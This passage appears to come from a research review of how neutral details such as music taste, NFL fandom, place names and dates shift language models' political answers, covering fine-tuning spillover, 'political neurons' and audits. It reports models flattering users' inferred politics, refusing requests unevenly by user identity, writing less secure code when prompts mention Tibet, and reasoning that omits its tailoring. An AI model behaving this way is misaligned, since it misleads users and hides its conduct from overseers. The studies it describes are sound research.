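When Terry asked the models to explain their most unusual ratings, some explanations were coherent and others were contradictory or nonsensical. The Southern model, for example, rated its support for gay marriage at 1 and then wrote that marriage equality is a basic human right. The coastal model's explanations were incoherent more often.

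Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denies having, or that they became less coherent. The dataset may also have added noise, because it repeats the same question about 100 times with a different answer each time, so the best a model can do is give each team a probability of about 1%. Training may have taught the models to spread probability over many short answers, and they may then have done the same with the ratings. Terry did not train a comparison model on a neutral preference, such as a favourite colour, which could have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

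Other research suggests that such a comparison matters. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small models on four political datasets and four neutral ones, including film reviews and mathematics. Across nearly 2,700 runs of the Political Compass, neutral data changed the scores about as often as political data did. Training Llama 3 8B on mathematics questions changed 48% of its answers, compared with 46% for a Canadian political dataset.

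A change in political answers after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the subject of the training data is related to politics. Opposite changes from two matched datasets are much stronger evidence. Graham and colleagues found opposite changes when they compared country music with pop, indie and hip-hop, but Terry did not find them when comparing Southern teams with coastal ones.

### Why music worked and sport did not

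The gap may come from the training answers, which differed more than the subjects did. The country music answers contained judgements about authenticity and decency, while a team's name reveals little about the person who supports it. A model could use those judgements to infer what sort of person was speaking, and then answer other questions as that person would. The gap is unlikely to come from music being far more partisan than sport, since neither was strongly polarised in the study of Facebook likes by Praet and colleagues.

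Graham and colleagues partly favour this explanation, and the mixed results for classical music fit it. An overlap between correlated features would fit it too, if strengthening the country music feature also strengthened a conservative one. On a conference poster, they write that they don't yet know the mechanism and ask whether someone could find the features responsible.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers indirect support for the idea of an inferred character. It examines how far behaviour learned under one prefix (text placed before the conversation) carries over to other prefixes. The researchers represented the character a model adopts under each prefix as a direction in its activations, called a persona vector. When they used unrelated web text to bring one prefix's persona closer to the model's default, later fine-tuning under that prefix had broader effects. The study covers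 transfer between prompts, not between music and politics, but it suggests that a model's persona can influence how far training spreads.

The choice of model may also matter. Country music had a much weaker and less consistent effect on Gemma than on GPT-4.1, so Qwen might have given a muddled result even with the music data. Terry's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 20 times the one Graham and colleagues used for Gemma. Other settings differed too, so the weights may not have changed 20 times as much, but the higher learning rate could help explain the incoherence. Nine numerical ratings are also a noisier measure than hundreds of written answers.

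Swapping the formats of the music and sports experiments would test the main explanation, that the attitudes in the training text matter more than its subject. A researcher could train one model on bare names of country artists and another on full sentences about why someone loves a Southern football team. If only the second model's politics shifted, that would support the explanation. Neither experiment addresses what happens when the user, rather than the model, is the fan.

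### General political neurons

If training on one subject changes a model's answers on another, the two may depend on some of the same neurons. Researchers have looked for shared neurons only between political topics. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) found in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* that a small amount of ideological training on one topic also changed a model's ideology on unrelated ones. Their dataset contains about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer.

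Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, used this dataset to look for the neurons involved in two Llama and two Qwen models. For each topic t they fine-tuned one copy of a model to the left and another to the right. They ran both copies on the same text and gave each neuron i the score

Sᵢ(t) = √(average over tokens of (aᵢ,right − aᵢ,left)²)

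where a is the neuron's activation in each copy. A high score means that the neuron behaves differently in the two copies.

Zhang and colleagues used a cut-off of 5% to select neurons for each topic. They classed the neurons selected for all six topics, about 4.35% of the total, as general political neurons. For each topic, they classed the remaining selected neurons, about 0.65% of the total, as topic-specific, so even a neuron selected for five of the six topics would count as topic-specific.

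The cut-off makes the two shares add up to 5%, so they don't measure how much of a model is political. The overlap between topics is more informative. About 87% of the neurons selected for any one topic were also selected for the other five. Some of that overlap may come from neurons whose activations vary widely on every subject, because the score doesn't adjust for how much a neuron normally varies.

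The researchers used activation patching to test whether the neurons affect what a model writes. They recorded the selected neurons' activations in a right-leaning copy of the model and inserted them into the original while it wrote answers. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each answer left (−1) or right (+1). Patching the general neurons moved the original model's answers to the right across all topics. Patching the neurons for one topic mostly moved answers on that topic.

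This evidence is causal but has some limits. The prompts told the models to write from a politically leaning perspective, so the test can't show whether patching would change the balanced text that assistants usually produce. Patching an equal number of random neurons would help show that the effect is specific to the selected ones, but Zhang and colleagues describe a random control only for their next experiment.

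In that experiment they tried to stop the spread between topics. They froze the general neurons' output weights during fine-tuning, by setting their gradients to zero, and let the rest of the model learn. They measured the spread as

R = √((1/5) Σ (Sᵢ' − Sᵢ)²)

Here Sᵢ and Sᵢ' are the model's average left–right scores on topic i before and after fine-tuning, and the sum covers the five topics it was not trained on.

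In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary right-leaning training gave an average R of 0.63. Freezing the general neurons reduced it to 0.42, while the model's slant on the trained topic still shifted about as much as before. With random neurons frozen instead, R was 0.69. Freezing the general neurons reduced R most when the training topic was crime, from 0.85 to 0.43, and barely reduced it when the topic was science, from 0.55 to 0.51.

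Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of about 20% across the four models. This figure seems to be the absolute drop in R, about 0.2, written as a percentage. Relative to the original spread, the reduction is between 33% and 40%, depending on the model. For Llama 3.2 3B, they report a drop of 0.20, but their detailed results give 0.15.

Freezing more neurons did not help further. When the researchers raised the cut-off to 25%, the average R for Llama 3.1 8B went back up to 0.58. They argue that a looser cut-off separates general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. But the larger frozen set should include the smaller one, so this doesn't fully explain why the spread returned. The unfrozen weights may have changed more to compensate.

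Training a model on one topic can change its answers on others without making it take a political side. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), researchers trained a model to match the range of answers people gave to surveys on one topic at a time, such as COVID-19. The match also improved on nearly every other topic. The model may have learned something general about how survey answers vary. Similarly, some of the neurons that Zhang and colleagues identified could handle the style of opinionated writing rather than a political position.

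A researcher could also apply their method to neutral subjects by freezing the general political neurons and then fine-tuning the model on the country music answers. If the model still learned to prefer country but its views on crime and education didn't change, those neurons would be a likely route from musical taste to politics. If its views shifted as much as they did without freezing, the link would have to run through other parts of the model.

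## Neutral details in prompts

The fine-tuning experiments trained the model to talk like a fan of country music. A user might also mention being a fan before asking about gun control. Changing the prompt in this way is the only kind of test outsiders can run on most closed models, because they can't read or steer the model's activations.

Models can infer people's politics from neutral details, as Lee and colleagues found with everyday words in online posts. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), people rated guesses about their own political views. One example guess was that a user supported policies that prioritise public health and education, based on their attention to health details and scientific evidence. The alternative response made no guess, because the user had mentioned nothing political.

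### Football fans and refusals

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) tested GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. They had the model write five short introductions for fans of each National Football League (NFL) team, and others for people of different ages, genders, ethnic groups and politics. Each conversation opened with an introduction, followed by a request that the model refused only some of the time, such as to explain how people cheat on tests or to argue for nationalising all major industries. The researchers sent more than 225,000 requests and used GPT-4o to label the refusals.

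Users' declared politics had a large effect on how often GPT-3.5 refused their requests. It refused requests for conservative positions 44% of the time when the user was conservative and 76% when the user was liberal. For liberal positions, it refused conservative users 68% of the time and liberal users 40%.

Football teams mattered less. Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers were refused more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, by 5 percentage points on requests for restricted information, 7 on right-leaning political requests and 10 on left-leaning ones. Refusals were higher for both kinds of political request, so this isn't mainly a shift to one side. Chargers fans also had the highest refusal rates of any team's fans, and choosing an extreme case tends to exaggerate a difference.

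To look for a political pattern, the researchers compared which requests the model refused for each group. Let r_q be the list of refusal rates for introduction q, one for each request, and let r_C and r_L be the average lists for declared conservatives and liberals. A group's "guardrail conservatism" is

G = average over q of [ρ(r_q, r_C) − ρ(r_q, r_L)]

where ρ is the correlation between two lists. A high G means that the model refused this group's requests in much the same pattern as it refused a declared conservative's. Across teams, G had a correlation of 0.42 with how Republican each fanbase was, so the fans' real politics accounted for about 18% of the variation.

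Geography may not fully explain the pattern. The Rams and the Chargers both play in Los Angeles, but Rams fans are more Republican, and GPT-3.5 treated them as more conservative. It also ranked New York's two teams correctly, though random guessing would get both pairs right a quarter of the time.

The introductions contained more than a team's name. One described a Minnesota Vikings fan who grew up in the Midwest. GPT-3.5 wrote the introductions and may have added its own stereotypes of each team's supporters, so the political signal could have come from a hometown or a tone of voice. A stricter test would change only the team's name.

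### Stated politics and other personal details

Newer models also adapt to a user's stated politics. To study what they call ideological mimicry, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models on ten contested topics, varying the loaded terms in a question, the political premise behind it, and a short biography of the user.

| What changed | Difference between opposite versions, on a five-point scale |
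|---|---|
| Loaded terms | 0.74 on average |
| Political premise | 1.14 on average |
| User's stated ideology | 0.61 to 1.48, depending on the model |

The premise result may arise partly because models accept the claims in the question. Across both question formats, loaded terms made closed models switch sides in 4.2% of question pairs, compared with 16.9% for downloadable models. But the closed models differed widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while the Claude and Gemini models each did so in less than 1%.

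The biographies are the closest of the three to a neutral detail. They varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education across 2,700 profiles. After accounting for the other characteristics, ideology explained 10% to 37% of the remaining variation in a model's answers. None of the other four explained more than 1.9% in any model.

A user's age or education had little effect on these models' political answers. But the profiles combined these details with ideology, and when a user is already described as conservative, their age adds less information about their politics. The study also included no musical tastes, hobbies or home towns.

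One sentence about the user's politics can greatly shift a model's answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans strongly disagree. Without information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. This fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

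Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models already assume a left-leaning user when the prompt gives no identity. When asked which answer the user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time, and they usually described the user as a researcher, pollster or academic. They also cite as evidence that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weaker evidence than it looks because there were only six models, and because the researchers used the starting position to calculate the shift, which would produce some correlation anyway.

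Sensitivity to a label differs from sensitivity to an opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short news reports containing evidence for both sides of a policy question. They added either a description of the user's political group, such as "Committed Conservatives", or a first-person opinion with no stated identity. Judge models scored each answer from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

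Changing the user's apparent group moved Kimi-K2.5's answers across a range of 15.8 points, but when the user stated an opinion, the model moved slightly away from it. Llama-3.3-70B was more sensitive to opinions, with a range of 10.3 points, than to groups, with a range of 4.6. Across all the models, those more sensitive to groups tended to be less sensitive to opinions (rank correlation −0.76). A model that resists a user's opinions may therefore still adapt to who the user seems to be.

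The effects of identity alone were also harder to see in the text. Judges found that 18% of answers treated one position as the only defensible one when the prompt gave no information about the user. This rose to 30% with a group description and 38% with an opinion. However, the prompt included an instruction to write for a user with this background and a request for an opinion, which encourages tailoring. The group descriptions were also openly political, unlike a preference for the Chargers.

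### When the adaptation reaches other subjects

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used a format closer to ordinary conversation. In 7,500 scripted chats with six commercial AI systems, the user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. The user then asked the system to guess their ideology on a scale from 0 to 10.

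The systems could infer a user's ideology, but not all of them acted on it. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with users of every political identity, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else, though it didn't move towards their views. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. All six systems adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so an inability to adapt doesn't explain the restraint on abortion.

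Grok's adaptation also spread to gun control, which the user had not mentioned before. This resembles the spillover from abortion to immigration in Anthropic's steering experiments, except that Grok was responding to a user whose other opinions it could infer.

Stored information can have similar effects in later conversations. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) stored opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination in either ChatGPT's custom instructions, which users write themselves, or its memory, which keeps details from earlier chats. They never named a party. They then asked eight broader questions in new chats.

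When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT with Republican-leaning custom instructions suggested church programmes and securing borders. With Democratic-leaning instructions, it suggested action on climate change and education for girls and marginalised groups. Its answers about recent scientific developments and the effects of climate change hardly differed between the two.

These are examples from one model, with a single answer per setting for most questions. The researchers found that the two Republican versions, one using memory and the other custom instructions, shared 23% of their distinct words on average, while the Republican and Democratic versions using memory alone shared 24%. The political pattern therefore rests on the researchers' reading of the answers, and they knew which persona had received each one. The stored details were also contested opinions. A test of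 neutral details could instead store only that the user likes country music.

### Place names and regions

Place names can change a model's work on tasks that have nothing to do with politics. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details to the instructions, such as who the code was for and where they were based. It tried 121 combinations of details, with five answers to each task.

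When the prompt had no added details, 19% of the code had security vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of answers had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or 8.2 percentage points, when calculated from the rounded figures.

The baseline mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system, so the comparison changes two things at once. A fairer baseline would be a prompt that mentions an industrial control system but no location, but CrowdStrike doesn't report that result. Each combination also produced only 250 answers, so the 8.2-point difference has a standard error of nearly 4 points, even if the answers were independent. Among 120 comparisons, a few would differ that much by chance.

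CrowdStrike reports that code became significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese government positions may have taught it to associate these names with negative traits, but it has no direct evidence for this. The test shows that mentioning a place that is politically charged in China can affect an unrelated task. Because it measured code security rather than political slant, and Tibet isn't a neutral place name, it can't show how mentioning Nashville or Portland would affect an answer about taxes.

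Studies of elections and international disputes often use language as a substitute for location. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) simulated users in European Union countries by writing prompts in each country's most widely spoken language. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the choice of language could alter a model's position because Turkish documents may more often support Turkey's side in the dispute over the Aegean islands, and Greek documents Greece's side.

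The language of a prompt can strongly affect a model's answers. Urman and Makhortykh, cited by Timoneda, found that Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. But changing the language changes every word in the prompt and doesn't specify where the user lives, since a Spanish speaker might live in Madrid or Miami. No published study appears to have changed only the user's home region and measured the model's political slant.

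### Dates

Dates have received even less attention. No study appears to have changed only the date or year in a prompt and measured how much the model's own political answers changed. The nearest evidence is *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), which asked six models to predict how people in 72 countries had answered survey questions in different years. Each pair of prompts differed only in the year.

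The predictions changed too little between years. In 80–87% of the pairs where public opinion had shifted at least moderately, the predictions for both years were closer to the real answers from the same one of the two years. For example, attitudes to abortion in Canada changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama-3.3-70B predicted similar answers for both years. If a year strongly activated the politics of its time, we might expect the predictions to differ more. This is only indirect evidence, because predicting what Canadians thought in 1999 is a different task from answering a question about abortion in a prompt that happens to mention 1999.

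A date in the system prompt can greatly change a model's factual answers, at least when the date determines which answer is correct. *ViAdminShift* (2026) uses questions about Vietnamese wards that disappeared in the country's 2025 administrative reform. Under an ordinary system prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the old information for 6% of the 80 wards. When the system prompt gave the current date as 1 January 2025, before the reform, the rate was at least 80%.

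Researchers testing how dates in prompts affect a commercial chatbot also need to consider when they send the prompts. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to rate 40 presidential actions twice a day for 30 days. On five of those days, Claude Opus 5 became noticeably more neutral, with no documented change to explain it. At its highest effort setting, it rated 14% of the actions as having no material effect, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. Mistral's ratings became milder after a change to its interface.

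If a researcher tested a prompt with one date on Monday and with another date on Friday, a change in the service could look like an effect of the date in the prompt. Sending both versions on the same day, in random order, would avoid this.

### Inferred politics or overlapping features

If a user mentions loving country music and gets a more conservative answer about gun control, two different mechanisms could have produced the same answer. The model may have inferred that the user is probably conservative and adapted its answer, which is a form of sycophancy. Or its direction for country music may overlap with a partisan direction, so mentioning the genre shifts the answer no matter who the user is.

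The model's written reasoning can't reliably settle the matter. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences on one of five scales, including liberal to conservative. Some prompts summarised the preference, while others contained raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The information came either in the user's message or through a tool, as it might when an AI agent looks up a user's files.

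Depending on the condition, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, though some may have matched it by chance. Among those answers, every model's reasoning less often included a decision to tailor the answer when the preference was implicit or came through a tool. These results combine all five scales, so results for the political ones may differ. Still, a model may have adapted to the user's politics even if its reasoning never mentions them.

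Changing the prompt would be more informative. If the user says that a neighbour loves country music, adaptation to the user should mostly disappear, while an effect of overlapping features should remain. If the user says that they can't stand country music, a model that adapts to the user might move left, but a feature that responds to any mention of the genre would still be active and might still push the answer right.

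A researcher could also state the user's politics in the prompt. If the musical detail matters only as a clue to ideology, it should have little effect once the prompt says the user is a liberal Democrat. Fu and colleagues found something similar. When they combined a political identity with an opinion, the total shift was well below the sum of the separate shifts. But their scale is bounded, and a model already near one end has little room to move further, so the result doesn't prove that the two signals work through the same inference.

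With an open model, researchers could test the two explanations more directly. Li, Chen and Saphra point to earlier work that controlled a chat model's internal representation of its user. Holding that representation fixed while adding the sentence about country music would show how much of the shift depends on the representation. Even then, the two explanations might be hard to tell apart, because the direction a model uses to represent a conservative user could overlap with the one it uses for country music.

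Steering experiments face the same ambiguity. If a researcher adds the country music direction while the model processes the user's question, the model may respond as though the user were a fan. Adding the direction only while the model writes its answer would make that less likely, and comparing the two versions would show how much the timing matters.
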